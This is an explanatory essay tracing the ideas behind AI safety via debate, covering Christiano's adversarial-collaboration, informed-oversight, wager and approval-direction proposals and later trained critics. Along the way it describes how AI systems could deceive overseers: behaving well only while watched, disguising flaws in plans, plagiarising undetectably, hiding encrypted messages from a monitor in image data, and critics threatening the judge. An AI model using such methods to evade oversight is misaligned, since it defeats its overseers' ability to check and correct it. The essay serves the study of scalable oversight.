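# The origins of AI safety via debate before the 2018 paper

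## Why a human overseer might need opposing arguments

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions honestly when people cannot check the answers. Two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who all worked at the AI company OpenAI at the time, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018. Paul Christiano had already written about several similar arrangements. In one, a critic earned a reward for finding flaws in somebody else's proposal. In another, the two sides of an argument bet on the claims they disputed. In a third, a person took advice from a friendly adviser and a hostile one without knowing which was which.

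All of these schemes address the oversight problem, which comes from the way people train many AI systems. The system gives an answer or takes an action, a person called the overseer rates the result, and a training procedure adjusts the system to produce highly rated results more often. Because human time is expensive, developers may train a second model to predict the overseer's ratings and do most of the rating. The rating is the only part of the procedure that depends on whether an answer is good. If the overseer rates a sound answer and a merely plausible one equally, they have the same effect on training, and if the plausible one gets the higher rating, the system learns to produce plausible answers.

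### What the overseer can check

How serious this is depends on the task, and in particular on what the overseer can still do without help.

A human overseer can teach an AI system some tasks by demonstrating them. For example, people can label photographs or pick up a block with a robotic gripper, and the system learns to imitate them. The people who supplied the examples can also see when the system makes a mistake.

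Other tasks are too hard for the overseer to do, but the overseer can still recognize a good result. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip through controls that make no intuitive sense to a person. A person could not demonstrate the right commands but can see whether the robot landed on its feet. Ratings are enough to train a system on such tasks, and the system can become far better at them than the person rating it.

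In other tasks, the overseer can neither produce a good answer nor recognise one. Someone buying a pension usually cannot work out which product is best or tell from the adviser's account whether the recommendation is sound, and will not see the result for decades. Christiano used financial advice as an example in *Human arguments and AI control*, an Arbital essay about users who rely on experts with no concern for them or for the truth. His other example was an undergraduate who wants to predict the outcome of a new high-energy physics experiment and can ask only physicists who are similarly unconcerned.

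Irving and colleagues compare the first two cases to P and NP, two classes of problems from complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need. P contains the problems a computer can solve efficiently, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check efficiently once someone supplies them. For example, a completed sudoku grid is easy to check even if the puzzle is very large and may take an enormous amount of work to fill in. The pension case corresponds to problems that appear to be harder than anything in NP.

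An overseer who would never have spotted a flaw in an answer may still understand it once somebody points it out, which is why schemes with opposing arguers might work. But the objection may also be wrong in a way the overseer cannot see, so somebody has to point that out too. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Bali sounds better than Alaska because it is warmer, until the traveller learns that their passport will not arrive in time. That objection sounds decisive until they learn of an expedited service that takes only two weeks. The traveller might feel able to judge at each stage, so an overseer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they need to hear opposing arguments.

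The same task can also be easy for one overseer and impossible for another. In *Advisor games*, Christiano observed that a person who can do a task unaided can ignore any advisers, so the game he proposed is only interesting for tasks the judge can't do alone. He added that researchers could create such tasks by handicapping the judge. For example, the judge could close their eyes during an image-recognition task, or a person with no medical training could choose between diagnoses.

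### Why rewarding convincing proposals rewards persuasion

Christiano explained the problem most plainly in the essay preserved as Arbital's *Adversarial collaboration*, where he imagines an employer who has hired a group of people much smarter than the employer. If the job is to lay out the components on a chip, and the employer can easily evaluate a layout, there is little difficulty. The employer can collect proposals, test them and pay according to the results, even if the staff rely on ideas that the employer could never follow.

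Now suppose the job is to design an AI that will be smarter than anyone involved and will act on its own. The employer can build what the staff propose and test it in many environments, but the tests cannot distinguish an AI that shares the employer's values from one that shares the staff's. An AI that shared the staff's values would want them to collect their reward, so it would behave just as the employer hoped while the employer was watching.

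If the employer instead pays only for proposals that they understand and that are clearly good, clever people will work on convincing the employer. Some of that work will go into having better ideas, since good ideas tend to be convincing and people often recognise a good idea that they could not have had themselves. The rest can go into presentation, or into finding ideas whose faults are hard to see.

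An employer who rarely accepts bad proposals can still end up with mostly bad ones. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is good, and that the employer accepts every good proposal and one bad proposal in a hundred. Out of 100,000 proposals, the employer accepts 100 good ones and 999 bad ones, so about nine in ten accepted proposals are bad. That is without anyone exploiting the employer's blind spots. Staff who look for whatever gets accepted will discover which bad proposals get through and submit more like them. Christiano similarly thought the employer should fear that most compelling ideas are not good, and should fear this more as ideas become more complicated and subtle faults more likely.

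The employer can reduce the risk by being more careful, but this takes more effort. In the invented example, the employer would have to cut the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand just to make an accepted proposal as likely to be good as bad. Christiano thought that being vigilant enough to make the approach safe could be harder than coming up with the idea oneself, in which case there would be no reason to hire anyone.

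The overseer may also be short of time. *Of arguments and wagers* (paulfchristiano, 2014) describes a judge, Judy, who must decide between two people arguing about, say, whether raising the minimum wage is a cost-effective way to fight poverty. Judy has much less time than they do and lacks much of the background, and a judge in her position often cannot even understand the key considerations. The intended application was delegating decisions to very intelligent machines, where the overseer has little time and the arguers have plenty.

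The argument assumes that wrong answers to hard questions can look as good to the overseer as right ones, which one could dispute. If honest reasoning were always more persuasive than dishonest reasoning, rewarding persuasion would do no harm. In the essay on expert advice that Arbital hosts, Christiano asked whether there is an inherent gap between the conclusions a system can reach and the conclusions it can convincingly justify to someone else, and he left the question open. Experience with human experts is only weak evidence that the gap is small. As he pointed out, they may follow the norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would benefit them, and they may not be very good at deception. A system trained only on the overseer's verdict might not share either trait.

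### From approval to argument

Much of this thinking appeared on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he wrote on Medium with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He described its contents as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". "AI control" was his name for the problem of getting AI systems to do what their users want.

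*Approval directed agents*, an early post by Christiano on Arbital, proposed an alternative to giving an AI a goal. In its example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a human called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide that it is doing so. Christiano expected small mistakes in specifying Arthur to be milder. If Hugh's ratings were careless, for instance, Arthur would behave carelessly too, and Hugh would soon notice. But Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them, so its decisions are limited by the abilities of the weaker of the two. In chess, Arthur would choose the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

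That ceiling is the oversight problem again, and Christiano first tried to raise it by strengthening Hugh. The ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can predict what Hugh would say if he had many assistants and the benefit of hindsight, or could think for much longer than he can in reality. Arthur could also advise Hugh on his ratings, or oversee a more capable successor. Christiano wanted oversight to keep pace with the systems under it. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he called this property scalability, meaning that AI systems should become more helpful as they become more capable. The approach resembles his later method, amplification, in which AI copies help a human with the parts of a hard question. But at every level, Hugh may still rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent that searches for high ratings may find exactly those actions.

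Christiano's essay on expert advice gives a different answer, starting with two definitions of a good action. Under the first, an action is good to the extent that the overseer would judge it good after a long, idealised process of reflection. Under the second, the overseer would instead judge it after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. Nobody can carry out the idealised reflection, but an AI system could plausibly learn to write the explanation, so the second definition is much closer to something an engineer could use. However, a system rewarded for its explanations will learn to make them compelling, whether or not they are honest, so the employer's problem arises again.

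Christiano concluded that the explanations would have to cover the evidence for and against a conclusion, and the alternatives to the option on offer. They might then look more like arguments than explanations. But someone must have a reason to present the opposing evidence and the alternatives, and in his set-up the user controls only the experts' incentives. In what he called a simple and classical example, the user asks one expert for a recommendation, asks a second expert to argue against it, and rewards whichever of them is more persuasive. Both experts are still rewarded for being persuasive, but the second now benefits from exposing faults that the user would have missed.

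### When the texts appeared

An essay by Christiano could have influenced the 2018 paper only if he wrote it before the paper was finished. The copies most readers find are on Arbital, an explanatory website, or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, and they often show a later date than the original or no date at all.

*Of arguments and wagers* has the most misleading date. LessWrong dates the post 10 January 2020, well after the debate paper, but Paul Christiano explained in a comment that the text was from 2014 and that he had only recently added it to his newer blog. He didn't give a month. *Approval directed agents* is easier to date because Christiano first posted it on 1 December 2014.

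The order of Christiano's blog index is the best evidence for dating two of the other essays. The index lists 41 titles without dates. *Approval directed agents* is second, and the thirty-fifth post, *Abstract approval-direction*, looks back on the same proposal. In the Arbital copy of that later post, Christiano wrote that the main advantages and concerns had become much clearer over the last year, which suggests a date around the end of 2015. If the index is chronological, as the positions of these two posts suggest, *Adversarial collaboration* (fifth) and *Human arguments and AI control* (twenty-ninth) were published between them. But two posts are limited evidence, and the index may follow some other order. *Advisor games* is not in the index, and its Alignment Forum copy is undated. It uses the blog's term "AI control" and does not mention the debate paper, which fits a date before 2018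 but does not establish one.

The first posts on amplification also lack a firm date, but they probably appeared by March 2017. In its newsletter that month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017), a research nonprofit, reported that Christiano had described "deliberation and amplification" as one of three directions for AI control.

| Text | First publication | Basis for the date |
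|---|---|---|
| *Of arguments and wagers* | 2014, month unknown | Christiano's comment on the 2020 repost |
| *Approval directed agents* | 1 December 2014 | Date of the original post |
| *Adversarial collaboration* | Not fixed; probably between December 2014 and the end of 2015 | Place in the blog's index |
| *Human arguments and AI control* | Not fixed; probably between December 2014 and the end of 2015 | Place in the blog's index |
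| *Advisor games* | Not fixed; probably before 2018 | Vocabulary only |
| First amplification posts | Not fixed; probably no later than March 2017 | MIRI's newsletter |
| *AI safety via debate*, first version | May 2018 | Date of the paper |
| Amplification paper, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* | October 2018 | Date of the paper |

The debate paper appeared five months before the amplification paper, but Christiano was describing amplification as a research direction at least fourteen months before the debate paper. The citations do not settle which idea came first either, because the revised version of the debate paper cites the amplification paper only as a 2018 work.

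## A second agent rewarded for finding flaws

In *Adversarial collaboration*, the essay about an employer whose staff are much cleverer than the employer, Christiano proposed hiring a second group. Team A tries to come up with an idea that the employer will think is good, and team B tries to convince the employer that it isn't. The employer is the judge and team B is the critic. In the copy on Arbital, Christiano wrote that parts of the proposal came out of discussion with Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, and that the whole story was a metaphor for the AI control problem.

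Team B looks for flaws, and the employer only has to decide whether the ones it reports are serious. Christiano thought this might help even when the employer has a clear measure of performance. For example, a chip layout could do well on every test because team A designed it around the tests, and team B would have a reason to point that out.

People who are paid to object may miss the real flaws, or they may win the argument without finding any. Most of the essay describes adjustments meant to prevent one or the other of these problems.

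### A critic that knows more than the proposer

Christiano wanted team B to be smarter than team A, know more, and have longer to think. If A can hide a flaw that B is too slow to find, the employer learns very little when B reports no flaws. How much stronger B should be depends on how harmful a delay would be compared with accepting a bad idea. An employer choosing the design of an autonomous AI would presumably give B much more time than one choosing a chip layout.

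He hoped that a good enough idea would look good no matter how smart team B was. This assumption matters a lot because a critic clever enough to find any flaw may also be able to make a sound plan look flawed. He gave no argument for it, though some of his later rules limit the damage if he was wrong.

Team B should also know everything team A knows, and eavesdrop on as much of A's thinking as possible. Suppose A considered a safer design and dropped it because it would look less impressive. If B had listened in, it could tell the employer, instead of having to guess from the finished proposal. This would make it very difficult for A to mislead the employer deliberately. Human teams can only eavesdrop on what people say or write down, but Christiano suggested that two machine intelligences might literally share the same mental state. The 2018 debate paper has a related idea, in which the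 debaters share activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally.

### Keeping the critic from winning too easily

A strong team B can nearly always find something wrong with a plan. If it is much smarter than team A, it can probably improve on whatever A proposes, and so call the plan suboptimal. An employer who rejected every plan B criticized would almost never adopt one.

Christiano didn't think this was a big problem. The employer can allow several rounds of rebuttal, in which A defends its idea or changes it to deal with the criticism. The employer can also require B to find significant flaws. If B can improve A's plan, the plan was not the best available, but at some point the employer should accept a plan in which B can find nothing seriously wrong. Even with both rules, the employer still has to judge which flaws are serious, and B will be trying to influence that judgement.

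Christiano expected B to try every available trick. It might claim that the problems are serious but too subtle to explain easily, make desperate emotional appeals, or try to frighten or threaten the person who would carry out the plan. He proposed calling some of these outcomes a tie, in which the employer doesn't use the idea and B gets no reward. Not using the idea is cautious, since B might be telling the truth about a subtle danger, and withholding the reward means that B earns money only from flaws it can explain. But the tie depends on the employer noticing the trick, and a frightened employer may think that B has won.

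Ties also mean that the scheme is not a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The teams' own preferences can have the same effect. Suppose team B would earn 10 for defeating a plan but gain 12 if the employer adopted it. Team B would do better to hold back its criticism, and team A, if it knew this, would do well to propose exactly the plan that B likes. Christiano's remedy was to make the rewards so large that both teams care much more about winning than about which ideas the employer accepts. With a reward of 1,000, a side benefit of 12 would hardly matter. But the remedy looks weakest in the case that motivated the essay, because control over a powerful AI could be worth more to the staff than anything an employer could pay them.

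Having several rounds gives A another way to exploit the reward. If A could return after a rejection and earn a reward for a second plan, it would have little to lose by submitting a bad one first, and the second plan might look better by comparison. Christiano's rule was that A should not be able to get more reward because its original plan failed. A may revise its plan during the rebuttals, before the employer decides, but after a rejection the employer should hire a new team, which Christiano called A'. The separate agents for each step in the 2018 paper are a similar precaution.

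### Paid for sounding good or for surviving criticism

Team B's reward is fairly simple, but Christiano saw two extreme ways to set team A's. The employer could reward A whenever its plan sounds good, whatever B later finds, or only if the plan survives B's scrutiny.

For example, suppose the employer wants software to pay a company's suppliers. Team A proposes a program that automatically approves any invoice from a supplier with a clean record. This would be fast and cheap, but a thief who got into a supplier's account could change the bank details and receive the money.

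If Team A's reward depends only on sounding good, it has no reason to remove the theft from its plan, because the employer is unlikely to notice the theft without help. Team A has no reason to hide it from Team B either. Team B reads the plan and explains the theft in one sentence, and the employer rejects the plan. Team A keeps its reward, and a new team proposes another plan, which may well have a different flaw of the same kind. Christiano expected many rounds of rejections.

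If A has to survive criticism, it will anticipate B's objections. It might add a rule that someone must telephone the supplier before the program accepts new bank details, which would make the plan better. Or it might replace the simple approval rule with a score built from four hundred factors, in which a change of bank details counts for very little. The same thief would still get the money, but B could no longer explain the flaw in a sentence and would have to show the employer how the factors combine. Either change could get A its reward, so A has no reason to prefer the one that protects the company.

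Christiano preferred paying for plans that sound good, if that works. If B finds no holes in a generic, good-sounding idea, the employer should feel fairly comfortable, because nobody designed the idea to get past B. The employer should be slightly less comfortable if A engineered the plan so that B could not explain its problems. Some invented figures illustrate how this could work out over 1,000 plans that all sound good to the employer, assuming every good plan survives criticism.

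| What team A's reward depends on | Good plans | Bad plans | Bad plans that B exposes | Plans accepted | Accepted plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding good | 50 | 950 | 931 (98%) | 69 | 72% |
| Surviving criticism | 500 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 750 | 67% |
| Sounding good, when good plans are very rare | 1 | 999 | 979 (98%) | 21 | 5% |

In the second row, A has fixed many of its plans and disguised the flaws in many others. The employer gets far more usable plans but should trust each one a little less. The third row shows why the condition "if it works" matters. Only one plan in a thousand is good, as in the earlier example of an employer judging alone, so most accepted plans are still bad. The employer would need a much better critic or a team A with some reason to fix its mistakes.

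Debate is closer to rewarding arguments that survive scrutiny, because the judge's verdict decides both agents' rewards. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar worry about using AI systems to do alignment research. It argues that optimisation pressure will concentrate the systems' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

The employer could also pay for good-sounding plans over several rounds, learning about new kinds of flaws from B in each one. Later plans would then have to sound good to a better-informed employer. Christiano thought this would eventually run into the same concerns about overfitting, which in machine learning means doing well on the training examples without learning what they were meant to teach. Here, A would learn to avoid the flaws the employer had heard about, leaving only those nobody had mentioned.

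He tried to get the best of both rules by adding a third team, C, better equipped than either A or B. In one version, A tries to produce plans that will survive B, and C then looks for further flaws in the plans that do. Team A does not care what C finds, so it has no reason to prepare for C's review. C therefore works like the test data that machine-learning researchers keep out of training. The employer would lose this advantage if C's verdict affected A's reward.

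In the other version, A tries only to sound plausible, and C coaches the employer before hearing A's suggestion. C is penalized if the employer accepts a plan that B's criticism later overturns. The coaching could make the employer a better judge, but the penalty alone would also encourage C to make the employer suspicious of everything, because C is never penalized when the employer rejects a plan.

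Christiano listed several measures the employer could combine with team B. The employer could hire people who are only slightly smarter than the job requires, limit the kinds of plan A may propose, or ask for plans in which any fault would be obvious. The employer could also hold back the reward until the idea has been in use for a while, with B helping to design the tests. Or the staff could advise on better ways of getting useful work out of smart staff. He did not think any of this was a complete solution, and he hoped that an employer who needed such a scheme would spend more time on it than he had. He wanted to understand how hard it is to delegate important problems to "very smart, very cutthroat reward-seekers".

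### When the overseer does not know what the agent knows

Christiano had asked for a critic that knows everything the proposer knows. In 2016 he and others treated the lack of that knowledge as a separate difficulty, which they called the informed oversight problem. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, stated it fairly formally in *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016).

In Taylor's version, agent A produces an output, $y$, and agent B gives it a score, $B(y)$, which is A's reward. B's goal is for A to produce outputs with a high value, $U(y)$. B is smarter than A and acts as the overseer, whereas Christiano's team B only tried to influence an overseer.

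A good score has to be what Taylor calls an efficient estimate relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict which way the score will be wrong. For every output that A might choose, A's expectation of the true value has to match its expectation of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}_A[U(y)] = \mathbb{E}_A[B(y)]$$

If this equation holds, the output that A expects to earn the most is also the one it expects to be best, so the reward encourages A to do what B wants. But if A knows of an output that B will overrate, the equation fails for that output, and A may earn the most by choosing it. B can make this mistake even if it is more intelligent than A, because while choosing the output, A may have had thoughts that B never had.

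Suppose a sudoku puzzle has many solutions, and B wants a few filled squares from any one of them. A solves the puzzle and gives B some of its squares. B can also solve the puzzle, but most of its solutions won't match A's squares, so it can't tell whether those squares belong to a solution or A made them up. B could tell immediately if it saw the rest of A's grid.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a survey of research problems by four people at MIRI, gives a more familiar example. A system learns to write novels from a collection of human novels. Even if it is much less intelligent than the person who rates its work, it can copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The reader could easily spot the copying by comparing the two books, but does not know which existing novel to check.

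Hidden messages are even harder to detect. In another of their examples, system A draws pictures of cats, and system B must check that A isn't using them to send messages to system C. The least important digits of the image data should be random. A can encrypt a message with C's public key, which encrypts messages but can't decrypt them, and put the result in those digits. Without C's private key, B cannot effectively distinguish the message from random digits, however intelligent B is. As jessicat points out, B then has to give every cat picture the same score, so the reward gives A no reason to leave the messages out.

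Taylor also reduced the problem to a pair of simpler tasks, using a function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit string and is easy to compute but, in practice, infeasible to reverse. In one task, B wants strings that come from an input beginning with 111. A can easily make one, but B cannot recognise it. In the other task, B wants strings that do not come from any short input beginning with 111. A is supposed to pick a string at random, and B cannot tell whether it did.

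In these examples, a critic's usefulness depends on its access to what A knows. In the task that asks for an input beginning with 111, A can prove that it did the work by handing over the input. In the task that forbids one, an honest A has no way to show that no such input exists. But a dishonest A knows the forbidden input that it used. A critic that shared A's mental state could name that input, and the overseer could run the function to check. A critic that saw only the string could do no better than the overseer. Similarly, in the cat picture example, a critic that had watched A encrypt the message could reveal the message and the random numbers that A used, and anyone could repeat the encryption to check. Christiano's advice about eavesdropping therefore matters a great deal, because in cases like these a critic can't make up for missing information by being more intelligent.

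jessicat considered letting B see A's thought processes, but objected that B would then need to understand something about how A's mind works, and she wanted a solution that assumed less about A. She also considered making A choose its strings in a provably random way, which would help with the forbidden inputs but did not seem to generalise well to other problems. Taylor and colleagues reviewed the methods then available for making machine-learning systems more transparent and called them a good first step, but said the work had not yet dealt with highly capable systems that might manipulate the people supervising them.

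### Asking the agent to report on itself

If the overseer cannot read A's thoughts, it could ask A to disclose what matters. According to Taylor and colleagues, Christiano suggested training a system to produce both an action and a report that helps the overseer evaluate the action. A system that writes novels would submit a story and a list of the books it copies from or refers to. The report should be as informative as possible, even if it lowers the story's score. But a list of books would not reveal a hidden message, and Taylor and colleagues did not know what form of report would be open-ended enough to expose offences that nobody had thought of.

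The system also has a reason to leave things out. William Saunders tried to remove that reason in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, an undated reply to Christiano. The idea was to reward the agent for the overseer's evaluation of its action plus a measure of how informative its explanation was. Suppose, using invented figures, that an overseer gives a copied novel 8 points before learning about the copying and 1 point afterwards, gives an original novel 5 points, and adds 2 for an informative explanation. An agent that copies and confesses gets 3, one that writes an original novel and explains it gets 7, and one that copies and says nothing gets 8.

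Saunders changed the order so that the overseer evaluates the action before reading its explanation. The overseer remembers all earlier explanations and rewards an explanation only for new information. The first time the agent copies a novel and confesses, it gets 10 points. If it does this again, the overseer recognises the trick and gives it 1 point, with nothing for the confession, so an original novel now scores higher. The agent has no reason to withhold its confession to protect later rewards, because the training procedure treats each action as a separate episode.

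The proposal resembles Christiano's idea of repeating the game with an increasingly experienced employer, except that A does the teaching. Saunders thought that it would make explanations much harder to train, since each kind would be rewarded only once. There might also be a period when the agent could already carry out a deception but could not yet explain it well enough, so nobody could tell that it was misaligned. The scheme also does not help with deceptions that have no general explanation, because what the overseer learned from one would not apply to the next.

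A separate critic avoids the conflict that Saunders was trying to manage. Team B loses nothing when the employer learns that a novel is a copy, so it is willing to name the original. The difficulty for Team B is finding out which book was copied, which the author already knows.

### Catching an imitator

One system can also look for flaws in another when the goal is to imitate people. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces something such as a picture of a face, and a discriminator tries to distinguish it from real examples. The generator is rewarded for fooling the discriminator. Taylor and colleagues considered training a system to answer questions as a particular person would, with a second system trying to detect the imitation. If the second system understood grammar but not content, the first would learn only to write grammatical answers. This is a reason to want a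 capable critic, as Christiano did, since the proposer improves only in ways that the critic can detect.

Making the discriminator more intelligent might not be enough here either. The Alignment Forum post *a possible training procedure for human imitators* credits Christiano with identifying the underlying problem, which is that the imitator can easily change its output in an important way without the discriminator noticing. The two also can't share a mental state the way Christiano wanted teams A and B to, because a discriminator that could see the imitator's thoughts would immediately know that the answer came from a machine, however good it was. A critic looking for flaws in a plan doesn't have this problem, because it already knows who wrote the plan.

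Taylor also connected these networks with argument, judging by the title of her post *Generative adversarial models, informed by arguments*. LessWrong's *GAN* (2021), an index of posts on the subject, dates it to 27 June 2016, almost two years before the debate paper.

### Critics that developers have trained

Developers have since trained language models as critics and have had to address several of Christiano's concerns. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then compare critiques of it. The contractors also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained imaginary bugs or nitpicks, because a critique can identify a serious bug and also make a false claim. Christiano's rule that team B must find significant flaws excludes nitpicks, but it may not exclude imaginary bugs,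 since they can sound significant.

More recent work suggests that critics can learn without a stronger model to teach them. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic that comments on another model's answer, which the other model then revises. An early version of the training produced poor critics. A two-stage version worked better, and its critics could also handle tasks they had not seen in training. However, the critic helps the model it criticises, so the experiment does not test what happens when one side gains by defeating the other.

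The evidence on weaker critics is mixed. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a way to train a strong model on a weak model's critiques, which may be helpful or misleading. The strong model revises its answer after reading each critique, and the training keeps the critique only if the new answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. This requires knowing the correct answer, and Christiano's employer doesn't know it. In *TraceForge* (2026), the critic had to distinguish real reasoning traces, the written steps by which a model reaches an answer, from generated ones. The developers had assumed that a smaller model could judge a larger one, but within a few hundred training steps the smaller critic was relying on shortcuts. It scored well on examples kept out of its training but gave the generator nothing to learn from. After the developers made the critic at least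 as large as the generator, using it to choose the best of four traces raised the traces' quality score to 0.82. This is only one system, and its critic detected imitations rather than explaining flaws, but the failure is what we would expect if Christiano was right to want a stronger team B. Making the critic a copy of the proposer would match their abilities and make it easier for them to share a mental state. But *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that the mistakes of AI systems with the same weights, data and training may be more correlated than those of people, so a copy might also miss what the proposer missed.

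## Settling arguments by betting on disputed claims

An employer who relies on a critic still has to hear every dispute between the critic and the proposer. If both think much faster than the employer, they can produce arguments faster than the employer can follow. In *Of arguments and wagers*, Christiano suggested that a judge could avoid hearing most disputes by having the two sides bet on how a hearing would turn out.

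In Christiano's minimum-wage example, Alice supports an increase, Bob opposes it, and Judy is the judge. Christiano first assumed that Judy could work out who was right if she thought for long enough. Before listening to either side, she offers a deal in which the winner of the argument gets 100 dollars and the loser pays 100 dollars. If Bob refuses, Judy can decide for Alice without spending time on the arguments. If both accept, she listens to their arguments, and her decision settles the bet.

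Alice and Bob are betting on what Judy will believe after hearing them, not on what the minimum wage does to poverty. This makes the bet easy to settle, because nobody has to wait years for a policy's effects or agree on how to measure them. But it also means the bets can't make up for Judy's weaknesses. If Alice knows a bad argument that would convince Judy, she should bet on winning with it.

### How the bets pay for the judge's time

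Judy wants to know how likely she is to side with Alice, so she needs to know the odds at which Alice and Bob would each bet. Suppose both will bet on themselves at 2:1, risking $200 to win $100. Someone who wins two times in three breaks even at those odds, so Alice and Bob must each think they have at least a 2/3 chance of winning. They can't both be right, because their chances add up to one.

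Judy can profit from this by taking the other side of both bets.

| Judy's decision | Bet with Alice | Bet with Bob | Judy's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice wins the argument | Judy pays 100 | Judy receives 200 | 100 gained |
| Bob wins the argument | Judy receives 200 | Judy pays 100 | 100 gained |

She gains 100 dollars either way. The money pays her for listening, and it gives her no reason to favour either side.

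More generally, suppose each arguer buys a ticket from Judy that pays $S$ dollars if that arguer wins. Alice will pay $pS$ for hers if she thinks her chance of winning is $p$, and Bob will pay $qS$ if he thinks his chance is $q$. Judy collects both payments and pays out on one ticket, so her profit is

$$(p + q - 1)S$$

In the example, $p$ and $q$ are both 2/3 and $S$ is 300. If Alice and Bob each thought they had a 60% chance, they would have to stake 300 dollars each for Judy to earn the same 100 dollars. At 51%, they would have to stake 2,550 dollars each. A small disagreement therefore justifies a hearing only if the arguers are willing to risk a lot on it.

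Christiano's procedure is to keep raising the stakes. If Alice and Bob become willing to bet at nearly the same odds, Judy can use those odds as her estimate and skip the hearing. If their odds still differ when the profit from betting with both of them is large enough to pay for her time, she makes the bets and listens to their arguments.

Raising the stakes also makes Alice's bets better reflect what she believes. She cares about Judy's opinion, so she may pay a little to influence it. Christiano thought she would probably risk 10 cents to win 1 cent, whatever she believed, if that helped her convince Judy. If she had an even chance of winning, this bet would cost her 4.5 cents on average. With the same chance of winning, risking 1,000 dollars to win 100 would cost her 450 dollars on average, and she would have to want Judy's agreement very badly to do it.

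### Betting on the parts of an argument

So far the bets only save time, because Judy must still be able to follow the whole argument if she has to hear it. To handle arguments too complex for her, Christiano let Alice and Bob bet on the parts as well.

For example, Alice might give Judy a short report on what to infer from a study, and Bob might reply that the study's analysis is so bad that Judy should ignore it. Judy then has the smaller question of whose version would be the more helpful summary for the argument about the minimum wage. Alice and Bob bet on her answer. If their odds converge, Judy uses those odds and moves on. If they don't, the bets pay her to hear the dispute, and any claim made in it can lead to another bet.

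When Judy reaches the main question, she already knows what she would probably have believed about many of the subclaims if she had checked them, so she never needs to evaluate the whole argument at once. She could have used the same method for any subclaims that were too complicated to check directly.

Irving and colleagues suggested something similar for debates that draw on several lines of evidence. One debater summarises the evidence and the other can challenge any part of the summary, until they are arguing about a single consideration. Irving and colleagues thought this would work perfectly if the considerations combine through a simple operation like addition, but were unsure whether it would work in general. The same doubt applies to Judy's approach. But the agents in a debate follow one line of argument to its end, whereas Judy can use the odds on many subclaims that she never hears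 anyone argue about.

Alice and Bob could also bet on disputes that aren't about facts, such as which wording better reflects the nuances of the evidence. This makes it important how Judy reads a claim. Under Christiano's rule, she may use what she has learned during the argument, but she has to interpret the claim as she would have at the beginning.

His example is the claim that "the ellipsoid algorithm is efficient". Computer scientists often call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but such an algorithm can still be too slow to be useful. If Bob makes the claim and Alice disputes it, Bob can't win by explaining the technical meaning unless Judy would have understood the word that way from the start. Without this rule, Bob could win the bet on the technical meaning while Judy went on to use the claim in its everyday sense.

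### Counting the trees in North America

Christiano illustrated the scheme with an argument about the number of trees in North America. Alice and Bob are experts on the subject, and Judy knows nothing about it.

Suppose first that Alice and Bob both know all the facts, and Bob wants to mislead Judy by giving double the true number of trees. Alice asks for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. Bob's figures have to add up to his total, so at least one of them must be too high. Alice disputes that one, and they divide the country into smaller areas, such as the land east and west of the Mississippi. They continue until they disagree about the number of trees on one hill, and that disagreement is easy to resolve.

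The three countries cover roughly 22 million square kilometres, so halving the area 25 times is enough to reach a patch smaller than one square kilometre. Judy has to check that the figures add up each time and then find out about one hill. She probably won't have to do even that, because Bob can see how the argument would end and shouldn't be willing to bet much on his false total. The 2018 paper applies the same kind of narrowing to counting prime numbers.

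Real experts would have different information and might both be honest. Christiano also doubted that geography was the best way to divide up the question. Alice and Bob might instead combine estimates from several methods, or estimate the number of each type of tree on each type of land. If they can agree on one of these estimates, Judy can use it. If they can't, they are in much the same position as before, except that Alice now expects to win the dispute with high probability rather than certainty. A much later variant, prover-estimator debate, also uses stated probabilities for subclaims.

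Trees are a convenient example because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one part must also be wrong. But a slanted account of the minimum wage might be slightly unfair in fifty places without containing a single claim that its author would clearly lose a bet on.

### Betting with the judge's attention

For long arguments, Christiano proposed replacing the dollars with "attention points", each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. At the start, she hands out enough points to cover the total time she is willing to spend. She hears a dispute if the bets on it would earn her more points than the number of minutes it would take. An arguer who runs out of points can't make any more claims, so one who keeps making bad claims can no longer take up her time.

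Bad luck could leave an honest arguer with nothing left to bet. Christiano's rule of thumb was that with $N$ comparable claims to bet on, the stake on each should be no more than about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the total pool. The square root arises because wins and losses partly cancel over $N$ independent even bets, so chance typically moves someone's total by about $\sqrt{N}$ times the stake on one bet.

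With 100 claims, the largest stake is one tenth of the pool, so 100 such stakes add up to ten times the pool. The figures below are for a case where Judy starts with 600 points, or ten hours.

| Number of claims | Largest stake on each | Total staked | Total as a multiple of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 2 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 60,000 | 100 |

Christiano treated the total staked as the time Judy would need to evaluate every claim, and the pool as the time she actually needs. In the second row, she gets the benefit of 100 hours of checking from ten hours of attention. He added that the saving could grow exponentially if each claim is supported by an argument with its own bets. For example, saving a factor of ten at each of three levels would save a factor of a thousand overall.

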